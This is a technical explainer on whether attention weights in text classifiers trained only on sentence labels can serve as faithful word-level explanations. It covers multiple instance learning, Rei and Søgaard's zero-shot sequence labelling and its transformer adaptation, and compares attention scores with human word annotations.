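# Word-level explanations from classifiers trained on sentence labels, and when attention weights can be trusted

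## Classifiers, attention weights and two meanings of a good explanation

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to a category, such as spam or a favourable review. Many classifiers are now neural networks, and many of these compute a number for each word while processing the text. Developers display these numbers as coloured highlighting and often present the highlighted words as the reason for the classifier's decision. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether those words are the reason.

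The highlighting is especially appealing where word-level labels are scarce. Suppose a company runs a writing tutor for language learners. It has thousands of sentences labelled "contains an error" or "contains no error", but nobody has marked the faulty words because that takes far longer. A learner who is told that a sentence contains an error will want to know where it is. Editors who screen scientific papers for hedged claims have a similar problem with the label "expresses uncertainty".

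Rei and Søgaard (2018) studied both cases in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*. One sentence in their learner essays contains the phrase "the person who was acting it was not Danny Brook". The two collections are of moderate size, with 33,673 sentences for errors and 19,542 for uncertainty according to *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (2021), which repeats the task with a newer kind of network. Both collections also have labels on individual words, which Rei and Søgaard kept out of the training and used only to check the result.

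A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit of text a model processes. A sequence-level label applies to a whole sentence or document, and a token-level label applies to one token. Weak supervision is training with labels coarser than the desired output. In Rei and Søgaard's version, called zero-shot sequence labelling, a model learns from sentence labels alone and then labels the tokens.

### From tokens to a verdict

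A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. At this stage "good" has the same vector whether or not "not" comes before it. The next part of the network, the encoder, turns each vector into another one, called the token's hidden state, which usually also reflects the neighbouring tokens.

Two kinds of encoder matter here. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) processes the text one token at a time, once in each direction, and updates a running memory at each step. The hidden state at a position combines the two memories, so the one at "good" can contain information about a preceding "not". A transformer processes the tokens together, in a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's new vector uses a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens, and the weights depend on how well pairs of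 tokens match. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that the older dispute about word scores mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers. Those classifiers contain a single attention mechanism, while a transformer contains many.

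The encoder delivers one hidden state per token, but the classifier has to give one answer per text. Attention pooling closes the gap. A small sub-network computes a score e_i for each hidden state h_i, commonly as

e_i = v · tanh(W h_i + b)

where the vector v, the matrix W and the constants b are all learned in training. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

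α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

These shares are the attention weights. The network uses them to average the hidden states into one vector for the whole text:

c = Σ_i α_i h_i

An output layer then converts c into a probability for each label.

This example applies an uncertainty classifier to the sentence "Aspirin may reduce swelling." The numbers are invented, and each hidden state has two entries instead of the hundred or more in a real one.

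| Token | Score e | exp(e) | Attention weight α | Hidden state h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |
| may | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | (2, 0) |
| reduce | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | (1, 1) |
| swelling | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 24.80, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The weighted average is c = (1.73, 0.19). Suppose the output layer multiplies the first entry by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results and subtracts 1, which gives 2.27. The logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, converts this to a probability of 0.91 that the sentence expresses uncertainty. With equal weights of 0.25, the average would be (0.75, 0.75) and the probability 0.44, so the weights determine the classification in this toy case, though they don't always do so in trained classifiers.

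Softmax makes the weights relative. If all four tokens had the same score, each would get 0.25, whether they all expressed doubt or none did. Because a sentence may contain several tokens of interest or none, Rei and Søgaard replaced the exponential with a function that first scores each token separately between 0 and 1.

Also, the 0.81 multiplies the hidden state at the position of "may", not the word itself, and the encoder could have mixed information from "reduce" or "Aspirin" into that state. A heatmap, the usual display, still shows the weight on the word.

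In the basic form of training, the computer compares the output probability with the sentence's label and adjusts every number in the network, including those that produce the attention weights, to shrink the difference. No part of this procedure checks whether the attention weights fall on the right words. If they fall on the hedges or the errors, it is because that helped the classifier label sentences correctly, or by accident.

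### From translation to heatmaps

Attention of this kind comes from machine translation. Earlier neural systems encoded the source sentence as a single fixed-length vector and translated from that, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one hidden state for each source word and computed a new weighted average of these states for each word of the translation. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

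Plotting the weights also showed how the words in the two languages lined up. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", then moved back to "Economic" and "European" for the next two words. Bahdanau and colleagues described the weights as reflecting the importance of each hidden state for the next output word. Anyone who reads both languages can check such a plot, because the correct translation of "Area" doesn't depend on the network. A classifier gives one label to the whole text, so there is no word-by-word counterpart to check its weights against.

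Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) applied attention to document classification in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. Their network pools words into sentence vectors and then sentences into a document vector, with separate attention weights at each level. A classifier has no partial translation to guide the scores, so they compared each word with a learned vector, which they likened to a fixed question about which word is informative. They wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. As evidence, they showed heatmaps of several reviews with high weights on words like "delicious" and "terrible". They also found that across the test set of Yelp business reviews, the weight of "good" tended to be low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while "bad" followed the opposite pattern.

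These two observations show that the weights vary with context in a way that makes sense to a reader, but they do not test what the rating depended on. Another result from the same work should have suggested some caution, though few readers would have taken it that way at the time. A version of the network that used plain averages instead of attention scored only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points lower on the six datasets. The two versions were trained separately, so the comparison does not show how much the attention model relied on its own weights, but most of the accuracy was evidently available without them.

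The habit of reading attention weights as reasons spread regardless. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight a direct indication of how important a feature vector is relative to the others. Their statement is about vectors inside the network, and it is easy but risky to extend it to the words of a text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already challenged this extension with experiments, which started the dispute. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, considers the early notion of "importance" abstract and ill-defined. Displays of attention weights remain in use. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) describes an interface for Epistemonikos, a non-profit platform for medical evidence that many physicians consult. A transformer predicts the type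 of a study, and one version of the display shades the background of each word in the abstract according to its attention weight.

### Plausible and faithful

Part of the trouble is that people call an explanation "good" in two different senses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Researchers usually measure the plausibility of highlighted words by how well they agree with the words people would mark. To assess faithfulness, they need to find out what the model's decision depended on, which human marks cannot show.

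An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, as an invented example shows. A classifier is trained on film reviews, and nearly all the training reviews of a film called *Moonport* are hostile. The classifier learns to treat the title as a sign of a negative review. Given the sentence "*Moonport* was awful", it predicts "negative" and puts most of its attention weight on "awful". This is possible because a BiLSTM can carry information about the title forward into the hidden state at "awful". Any human judge would approve of the heatmap, but if another title replaces *Moonport*, the prediction turns positive. The heatmap hides the classifier's reliance on the title, which is the fault a developer would want to find.

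The makers of the IMDb collection, 50,000 film reviews that many studies use, expected this shortcut. According to the collection's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. The makers therefore allowed at most 30 reviews per film and put different films in the training and test sets. A model can still learn titles during training, but memorising them doesn't significantly improve its test results.

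How much faithfulness matters depends on the user. The learner with the writing tutor mainly wants the highlighting to fall on the error, and if it reliably does, she loses little when the network reached its verdict another way. A developer looking for shortcuts needs faithfulness, and Bastings and Filippova observe that most papers on attention as explanation are aimed at this user, often implicitly. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

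They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. Better performance by users does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlighting than without it, although it never reflects how the system decides.

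### Rival scores for the same words

Attention is one of several ways to give each token a number, and much of the later evidence compares it with three others.

- Leave-one-out scores a token by how much the output changes when one removes it. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) developed the general idea of erasing parts of a network's input or of its internal vectors.
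- Gradient saliency scores a token by how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the token's input vector. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) computes it as the size of the derivative of the class score.
- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes words at random many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, with more weight on the versions closest to the original text. The coefficients of the linear model are the word scores.

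The three methods are related. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library that still includes LIME, treats a gradient as the limiting case of ever smaller changes to the input. All three measure how the input affects the output, whereas an attention weight is an intermediate value in the computation. In the *Moonport* case, leave-one-out would give the title a high score, because removing it changes the verdict.

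Ribeiro and colleagues also give a real example of the opposite mismatch, an explanation that is informative because it looks absurd. They examined a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism", which supports LIME's explanation. A method that favoured sensible-looking words would have missed the classifier's reliance on header words.

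None of these scores is a gold standard. Bastings and Filippova warn that removing a word can leave a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then change for that reason alone. LIME fits a linear approximation to a model that may be highly nonlinear, even near the text being explained.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model's computation and loses information, so on some input it will deviate from what the model did. They consider it unproductive to refute methods by finding such counterexamples, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, attention weights might be good enough for detecting hedges but useless for film reviews, or good enough for most reviews but misleading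 for reviews of films that were common in the training data.

The proposal is sensible, but it requires a way to measure the degree of faithfulness, a problem that Jacovi and Goldberg left open in 2020 and that is still open. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies with different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that results can vary with the task and the model, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the criteria in use disagree even on how they rank explanations. Even when faithfulness is treated as a matter of degree, a check must at least be able to refute the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states. Showing a reader a few heatmaps with sensible words in dark red does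 not meet this requirement.

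## Training on sentence labels and reading out word labels

Attention weights rank the words of one sentence against each other, but the writing tutor needs a yes or no for each word. Its training data contain yes-or-no labels only for whole sentences. To get word labels from these, a developer has to assume something about how a sentence's label depends on the labels of its words.

The usual assumption comes from multiple instance learning, in which a model learns from labelled bags of unlabelled items, called instances. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative if none is. With 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the bag's label Y is the largest of the unknown instance labels y_k:

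Y = max_k y_k

Drug testing is a classic problem in multiple instance learning, and Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) still use it as a benchmark in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. A molecule can take several shapes, and it has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target. The experiment labels the molecule but doesn't identify which shape bound. For the tutor, the sentence corresponds to the molecule (the bag) and its tokens to the shapes (the instances).

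If a sentence is labelled "contains no error", every token in it is known to be correct, whereas "contains an error" means only that at least one token is wrong. A model therefore learns much about individual words from the negative (error-free) sentences. Ilse and colleagues built bags of handwritten digits that were positive if they contained a 9. A negative bag of 100 images has about 11 examples of each of the other digits, all known to be negative, and the task gets easier as the bags grow.

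The assumption fits labels for errors and hedges almost by definition, but it doesn't fit labels for review sentiment. Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, show a two-star restaurant review that praises the burger, the fries and the chocolate shake but complains about the drive-thru. Because a single complaint or compliment doesn't determine whether a review is negative or positive, they assume only that the document's label is some unknown function of the labels of its parts.

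Ilse and colleagues also assume that the instances have no order and do not depend on each other, which is false for words. For example, one of the errors that Rei and Søgaard's classifier found was "depended", a valid English word in the wrong form for its sentence. To catch it, the encoder has to use information from the neighbouring words, which also makes it hard to attribute a score at one position to one word.

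### Pool first or classify first

The most literal way to build such a model is to score each instance and use the highest score as the bag's score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which uses multiple instance learning to score the steps of a solution when only its outcome has a label, points out that this assigns all the credit to a single instance and can make training unstable. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) notes that a single negative instance with a wrongly high score turns the whole bag positive. Averaging the scores can instead hide a single error. If one token in a sentence of 20 has a score of 1 and the others have 0, the average is 0.05, close to the score of a sentence with no errors.

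Attention offers a weighted average that training can adjust, but a designer still has to decide what to average. One option is to pool the hidden states and classify the result, as in the networks described so far:

output = g(Σ_i α_i h_i)

The other is to classify every item separately and pool the results:

output = Σ_i α_i g(h_i)

Here g stands for the classifier. Ilse and colleagues pooled the hidden states before classifying. Instance labels are unknown during training, so an instance classifier may be poorly trained, and its errors then carry over to the prediction for the bag. They tested this on 100 images of colon tissue, cut into small patches around the cell nuclei, where an image counted as positive if it contained at least one epithelial nucleus. Pooling hidden states with attention gave an accuracy of 0.904, against 0.842 for the maximum of the patch scores and 0.772 for their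 mean. On 58 images of breast tissue, attention reached 0.745, the maximum 0.614 and the mean 0.672. However, a plain average of the hidden states reached 0.741 on the breast images, so nearly all of the advantage there came from pooling hidden states instead of scores, and very little from attention. With so few images, none of these figures is very precise.

The drawback of pooling first is that the network never classifies individual items. It produces only weights, which Ilse and colleagues describe as a proxy for instance scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* is more critical of using attention weights this way, because nothing directly ties them to the rule that a bag is positive if at least one instance is. The result can be a degenerate solution.

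Angelidis and Lapata built a network that classifies each segment of a review, either a sentence or a clause, before combining the results. A convolutional network turns each segment into a vector by combining the words within short windows, and a classifier produces a probability for each rating from that vector alone. A separate recurrent network reads all the segment vectors in order and computes the attention weights. The prediction for the review is the weighted sum of the segment predictions. For comparison, they built a version of Yang and colleagues' hierarchical network that uses the same attention mechanism to pool vectors instead of predictions. Because this network does not make predictions for single segments, they assigned each segment the prediction for the whole review.

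In one four-star review, the network that pools first gave every clause a score of +0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1, including "but nothing wowed me". The network that classifies first gave +0.43 to the clause about the bright, clean restaurant, −0.07 to "but nothing wowed me" and −0.10 to the complaint about lukewarm food. Angelidis and Lapata also multiplied each score by the segment's attention weight, which moves unimportant segments towards neutral, and compared the results with crowd workers' judgements. They measured agreement with macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall and counts each class equally. Classifying first scored higher on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 6.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant on two.

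In this design, the output is exactly the sum of each segment's prediction times its weight. A segment's prediction depends only on that segment, but its weight also depends on the other segments, so editing one segment can change the contribution of another.

A word often needs context to make sense, whereas a clause usually doesn't. *Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning* (2017) uses some context by training a convolutional network on sentence polarity to produce a polarity score for every word. A BiLSTM or a transformer can use far more context. The output can still be a sum of word scores, but the score at "awful" may then depend on the title, as in the *Moonport* example. Classifying each word before summing shows how the scores produce the output, but the encoder remains as opaque as before.

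### How a sentence label trains a word's weight

With a linear output layer, the two designs are the same. Multiplying the pooled vector by the output weights w gives

z = w · c = w · Σ_i α_i h_i = Σ_i α_i (w · h_i)

so it makes no difference whether the network pools or multiplies first. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call w · h_i the polarity score of the token. Write it as s_i. It measures how strongly the hidden state at position i supports the positive label, and z is the attention-weighted average of this support.

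The linear case also shows how a label for the sentence can train a weight for a word. Training changes the score e_i according to its effect on z. Raising e_i increases the weight of token i and, because softmax weights sum to 1, takes weight from all the others. In symbols,

dα_i/de_i = α_i (1 − α_i), and dα_k/de_i = −α_k α_i for every other token k.

Multiplying each of these changes by the support of its token and adding them up gives

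dz/de_i = α_i s_i − α_i Σ_k α_k s_k = α_i (s_i − z)

For a positive sentence, training increases z. A token therefore gains weight if its hidden state supports the label more than the current average does, and loses weight if it supports the label less. Sun and Lu find the same difference between a token's support and the average when they analyze a closely related form of attention.

With output weights 2 and −1, the earlier example, "Aspirin may reduce swelling", gives these values. The constant in the output layer is not included in z because it does not affect the derivative.

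| Token | Support s | dz/de with equal weights (z = 0.75) | dz/de with the earlier weights (z = 3.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | −1 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| may | 4 | +0.81 | +0.59 |
| reduce | 1 | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| swelling | −1 | −0.44 | −0.17 |

With equal weights, "reduce" is slightly above average and gains weight. Once "may" has most of the weight, the average is much higher, so "reduce" falls below it and loses weight even though its hidden state hasn't changed. Each column sums to zero apart from rounding, because any weight one token gains is lost by the others.

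How far the scores move also depends on how wrong the prediction is. With the usual logarithmic loss, training multiplies each derivative by 1 − p in a positive sentence, where p is the predicted probability of the positive label. That factor is 0.56 with equal weights and 0.09 with the earlier weights. Once the classifier is confident and right, the attention weights hardly change, even if they are on the wrong words. In a negative sentence the signs reverse, and weight moves to the tokens that support the positive label least.

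The formula also suggests that the output layer has to learn something about the words before attention can learn which ones to favor. At the start of training the output weights are random, so no token supports the correct label much more than the average, and updates don't consistently raise or lower any token's score. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes this order for LSTM models, which first learn to "translate" informative words into labels and then attend to them.

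More recent mathematical work on simplified networks supports this. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) finds that after one training step the output weights already point partly towards the signal, while attention has not yet developed. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) states in its subtitle that attention learning can lag output layer learning. In its analysis, the push on the decisive symbol's attention score grows with the gap between output weights, so attention has nothing to learn from when there is no gap.

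*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) also gives reason for optimism about where the weight ends up. It proves that a single training step on the word vectors is enough to capture the importance of each token in the dataset. But importance here is a statistical property of the training data, so a film title that occurs mostly in hostile reviews would also count as important.

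### What the sentence label leaves open

The loss depends only on z, and many combinations of weights and hidden states produce the same z. If the hidden state at "may" had a support of 14.08 instead of 4, and all four weights were equal, z would be (−1 + 14.08 + 1 − 1)/4 = 3.27, as before. The prediction would be the same and still depend mainly on "may", but the heatmap would be a uniform grey.

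Sun and Lu trained classifiers on film-review sentences, using attention scores with a divisor λ that the developer sets in advance. A large λ makes the attention weights more even. They then compared the scores of words that occur mainly in positive or mainly in negative reviews with those of neutral words. With λ = 10, both positive and negative words generally scored higher than neutral ones. With λ = 100, the positive words scored lower than the neutral ones, so reading the scores as importance would have been misleading. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 82.2% to 81.2%. With λ = 100, the classifier was in effect taking a plain average of the words' support values s_i, which had grown large enough to determine the decision.

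Sun and Lu also added a penalty to training that made the attention scores easier to interpret even with a large λ. The penalty did not significantly improve accuracy, so training on sentence labels alone did not favor the solution with more interpretable scores.

Sentence labels also don't determine which word's vector carries the evidence. A BiLSTM could produce the vector (2, 0) at "swelling" and (0, 1) at "may", because its memory still holds the hedge when it reaches the last word. By the formula, training would then raise the weight of "swelling". The loss would be no higher, but a user would see the wrong word highlighted.

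Sometimes the training data don't contain enough information to identify the right word. If every hedged sentence in a collection contained both "may" and "be", and no other sentence contained either, a classifier could learn to rely on "be" and get every sentence right. Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, observe that research has focused on whether algorithms can learn the labels of bags (here, sentences), and propose a theoretical framework for checking whether they can learn the labels of instances (here, words). High accuracy on sentences doesn't establish that a classifier has learned the word labels.

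Redundant evidence causes a further problem for an editor who wants all the hedges marked. Suppose a sentence contains two hedges with supports of 4 and 3. Both gain weight at first, but once the average z passes 3, the weaker hedge begins to lose weight to the stronger one. Either hedge is enough to make the label "expresses uncertainty" correct, so training on that label doesn't require the classifier to find both.

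### Scores that can serve as labels

Rei and Søgaard's design deals with some of these problems by avoiding softmax. Softmax suits translation because its exponential function concentrates the weight on one word, which aligns it with a word in the other language. But relative weights make hedges harder to find. Three equally strong hedges can get at most a third each, and in a sentence without hedges, the weight still has to go to other words. For example, one of the internal attention mechanisms of a transformer in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* finds hedges well elsewhere, but gave 0.67 to "shown" in a sentence that states a fact about immune cells without any hedging. No fixed threshold can separate hedges from other words under these conditions.

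Rei and Søgaard keep most of the network from the first example. Each word enters as a pretrained vector combined with one built from its letters, which helps with misspellings. The BiLSTM and the scoring network then produce a raw score e_i for each word, as before. The change comes at the next step, where each raw score goes through the logistic function separately:

ã_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−e_i))

This is the score that serves as the word's label. A word with a score above 0.5 counts as positive, and the number of such words in a sentence can be anything from none to all. For pooling, the network still needs weights that sum to 1, so it divides each score by the total:

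a_i = ã_i / Σ_k ã_k

Rei and Søgaard pool first, taking the weighted average c = Σ_i a_i h_i, and then pass c through another layer and a logistic output to get the probability p that the sentence is positive. Because the extra layer is nonlinear, the output is not an exact sum of word contributions, and the formula from the last section holds only approximately.

The division creates a difficulty of its own. The scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 produce the same weights as 0.09, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, and therefore the same verdict. The loss on the sentence label depends only on the ratios between the scores, so it gives no meaning to a threshold of 0.5. Rei and Søgaard anchor the scores with two additional losses. With Y_j for the true label of sentence j, the three parts are:

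- L1 = Σ_j (p_j − Y_j)², the ordinary error on the sentence label.
- L2 = Σ_j (min_i ã_i)², which pushes the lowest score in each sentence to 0, on the grounds that not every word can be positive.
- L3 = Σ_j (max_i ã_i − Y_j)², which pushes the highest score to 1 in positive sentences and to 0 in negative ones.

The total is

L = L1 + γ (L2 + L3)

with γ = 0.01, a value they chose in development experiments.

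L3 expresses the assumption of multiple instance learning as a loss. On its own, it would train a classifier that scores every word and takes the maximum, so Rei and Søgaard in effect add a small amount of word-by-word classification to a network that otherwise pools the words before classifying. In negative sentences, L3 lowers the highest score until another word's score is the highest, so it eventually acts on all the words. In positive sentences, it raises only the score that is already highest, whichever word it belongs to.

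Suppose "Aspirin may reduce swelling" is labelled as expressing uncertainty, the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.8, and the words have scores of 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. L1 is 0.04. L2 is 0.09, because the lowest score should be 0, and L3 is 0.01, because the highest should be 1. After multiplication by γ, L2 and L3 together add only 0.001 to the loss. If the true label were "no uncertainty", L3 would rise to 0.81 but still add less than 0.01. L2 and L3 therefore affect the scores only slightly, and the sentence label dominates training.

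The logistic function does not end the competition between hedges either. With a linear output the derivative becomes

dz/de_i = a_i (1 − ã_i)(s_i − z)

which is the earlier formula with a brake, 1 − ã_i, that slows a score down as it approaches 1. A weaker hedge still loses once the average has passed it. What has changed is that two hedges of similar strength can now both score 0.9, where softmax would have given them no more than a half each.

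### One number with two jobs

The scheme marks evidence for the positive class only. A high score is supposed to mean "this word is an error" or "this word is a hedge", and no score marks evidence against the label. This matters little for errors and hedges, since few words are evidence that a sentence is free of errors, but it matters more for sentiment. Rei and Søgaard trained one classifier to detect positive tweets and another to detect negative ones, and both gave "disappointing" a high score. They attribute this to negative words being useful evidence that a tweet is not positive.

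The design uses the same score as an attention weight and as a label, and the example shows that these uses can conflict. The classifier for positive tweets should give "disappointing" a high attention weight, because in a tweet that is not positive, training moves weight to the words that support "positive" least. But the word should have a low score as a label, and L3 pushes the score down. With γ at 0.01, the score can easily stay high. A user who reads the highlighted words as positive would then be wrong about "disappointing", even if the classifier did rely on it.

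Rei and Søgaard state that the added losses give the model no additional information and serve to bring the scores into a range suitable for a yes-or-no decision. This makes the scores readable without making them faithful. For example, a BiLSTM could give the full stop a score of 1 whenever the sentence contains a hedge, and give every other token a score close to 0. In a sentence without hedges, all the scores would be close to 0. The lowest and highest scores would satisfy L2 and L3, and the hidden state at the full stop could give the output layer the information it needs to classify the sentence correctly. All three losses would then be near zero, even though the model would label only full stops as hedges.

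Rei and Søgaard also derived word labels from gradient saliency, applied to the loss as if the correct sentence label were 0. Words that would have to change most to make the sentence negative get the largest values. These values have no natural threshold because they vary with the length of the sentence and the confidence of the prediction, so Rei and Søgaard marked outliers, defined as words whose gradient lay beyond 1.5 standard deviations in their sentence. If all the gradients in a sentence are similar, this rule marks nothing. The gradient method needs neither the logistic scores nor the extra losses, and it works on a BiLSTM without attention, but its labels agreed less well with human ones.

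### The transformer version

In 2021, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei's *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* adapted the method to RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. A classifier built on such a model normally predicts the label from the output vector of a special token at the start of the text. Bujel and colleagues instead apply Rei and Søgaard's pooling module to the output vectors of the ordinary tokens, which replace the BiLSTM's hidden states. The losses are nearly the same, except that the sentence loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error and γ is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

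A transformer's tokens are often pieces of words, while the human labels used for checking apply to whole words. A misspelling such as "shutel" may be split into several tokens. Bujel and colleagues give each word the highest score among its pieces, so one high-scoring piece is enough to mark the whole word.

Without further changes, this worked badly for hedges. In a sentence with the hedges "may" and "seems", every token scored 0.99 except the final full stop, which scored 0.00. In a sentence without hedges, every token scored 0.00. Bujel and colleagues explain that the transformer's many layers of attention have already distributed the information across the tokens before it reaches the pooling module. If every token already contains the information needed to label the sentence, the module can predict the label without singling out the hedges.

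These scores also nearly satisfy the added losses. In the hedged sentence the lowest score is 0 and the highest is almost 1, and in the other sentence the highest is 0. In effect, the system copies the correct sentence label onto every word. The full stop in the hedged sentence is the only token there that it does not mark, which is the reverse of my hypothetical example.

To concentrate the weight, Bujel and colleagues raise each score to a power β before dividing by the total:

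a_i = ã_i^β / Σ_k ã_k^β

They call this weighted soft attention. With the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, setting β = 1 gives the first token 0.9/1.8 = 0.50 of the weight. With β = 2, the squared scores are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, so the first token gets 0.81/1.08 = 0.75, and with β = 3 it gets 0.90. The score used as the word label is still ã_i, not raised to the power β, so β affects the word labels only through training.

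Raising scores to the power β cannot separate equal ones, since four scores of 0.99 give four weights of 0.25 whatever β is. With a linear output, however, it multiplies the derivative dz/de_i by β, so small differences in support move the scores further apart early in training. This early separation matters because the factor 1 − ã_i, which slows learning, is only 0.01 at a score of 0.99, so a token's score hardly changes once it gets there. This is probably part of why squaring helps. Bujel and colleagues' own explanation is that squaring encourages the model to direct information through fewer tokens.

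With β = 2, "may" and "seems" both scored 0.99 in the same hedged sentence. The word "not", which is not a hedge, scored 0.94, and no other token scored above 0.21. Bujel and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 4 and chose 2 because it improved token labelling on the development data, which is set aside for such choices, without harming sentence classification. They therefore used human word labels in designing the network, though not in training it.

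## Comparison with words marked by people

Rei and Søgaard kept the word labels out of training, then used them to count how many of the highlighted words people had marked. In 2018, most evaluations of attention weights still consisted of looking at a few heatmaps.

The usual measures are F1 and mean average precision (MAP). F1 combines precision P, the share of highlighted words that people had marked, with recall R, the share of marked words that the classifier highlighted:

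F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on the threshold above which a word counts as highlighted, while MAP depends only on how the scores rank the words. Suppose a sentence contains two hedges, and a classifier ranks one first and the other fourth. If the threshold lets the top two words through, precision and recall are both 0.5, and so is F1. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each hedge's rank, here 1/1 and 2/4, which gives 0.75. MAP is the mean of average precision over sentences. The tables below give both measures as percentages.

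### Hedges and learner errors

Rei and Søgaard compared their attention scores with gradient saliency, a simple word-frequency score, and a BiLSTM tagger trained on the word labels themselves. The tagger shows roughly how well a network of this type can do. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Source of the word scores | Hedges: F1 | Hedges: MAP | Errors: F1 | Errors: MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
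| Tagger trained on word labels | 79.08 | 96.54 | 34.76 | 59.13 |
| Attention | 73.26 | 87.86 | 28.27 | 47.79 |
| Gradients, same network | 16.18 | 80.38 | 21.65 | 44.52 |
| Gradients, BiLSTM without attention | 12.92 | 77.90 | 20.80 | 46.12 |
| Word frequency | 26.59 | 81.78 | 24.63 | 37.75 |

Attention did best among the methods that used no word labels. For hedges, it reached 93% of the tagger's F1, and an editor could use the highlighting with little change. About 77% of the words it highlighted were hedges, and it highlighted 70% of all hedges.

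Most of the gap in F1 between attention and gradients comes from the threshold for marking words. On hedges, attention leads the gradient score from the same network by 57 points in F1 but by only about 7 in MAP. The gradient method marks words whose gradient stands out within their own sentence, and some word may well stand out even in a sentence without hedges. That is probably why only 9% of the words it marked were hedges. MAP doesn't reflect these errors because sentences without hedges have no correct ranking and are left out of the average.

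The word-frequency score uses no neural network. For each word, Rei and Søgaard took the word and the two- and three-word phrases containing it, calculated the share of each one's occurrences that were in positive sentences, and averaged these shares. The score can pick out modal verbs like "may", but it doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. On hedges it still reached a MAP of 81.78, six points below attention and slightly above both gradient methods. Evidently a method can find most hedges by learning a list of keywords, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that a classifier has used the context of a sentence.

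Agreement with the words people marked is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Rei and Søgaard computed the frequency score without using the BiLSTM, so the score contains no information about how that network classified sentences. Yet it ranks the hedges almost as well as the network's attention weights do.

Learner errors depend less on keywords, since a correct word in the wrong place is also an error. Word frequency is close to useless here, with a MAP of 37.75, compared with 33.95 for random scores, which Bujel and colleagues later measured on the same essays. Attention reaches 47.79, so its scores contain information about the errors, but a learner would find them only moderately helpful. Their precision is 28% and their recall 30%, which means that annotators considered more than two-thirds of the highlighted words correct, and that most errors go unmarked. The tagger had a precision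 of 49% but found only 27% of the errors.

On this task, MAP gives a better idea than F1 of what the classifier has learned. Random scores reached an F1 of 23.19. If they mark half of all words, this implies that about 15% of the words in the essays are errors, and a program that marked every word would get an F1 of about 26. The F1 of 28.27 for attention is not far above that.

Some errors also have no obvious location. Rei and Søgaard's classifier highlighted "Internet" where the learner had left out "the" before it. It also highlighted "specifying", and they suggest the reason may be that there was no comma before the word. In both cases the error is something missing between words, so the annotators had to choose a word to label.

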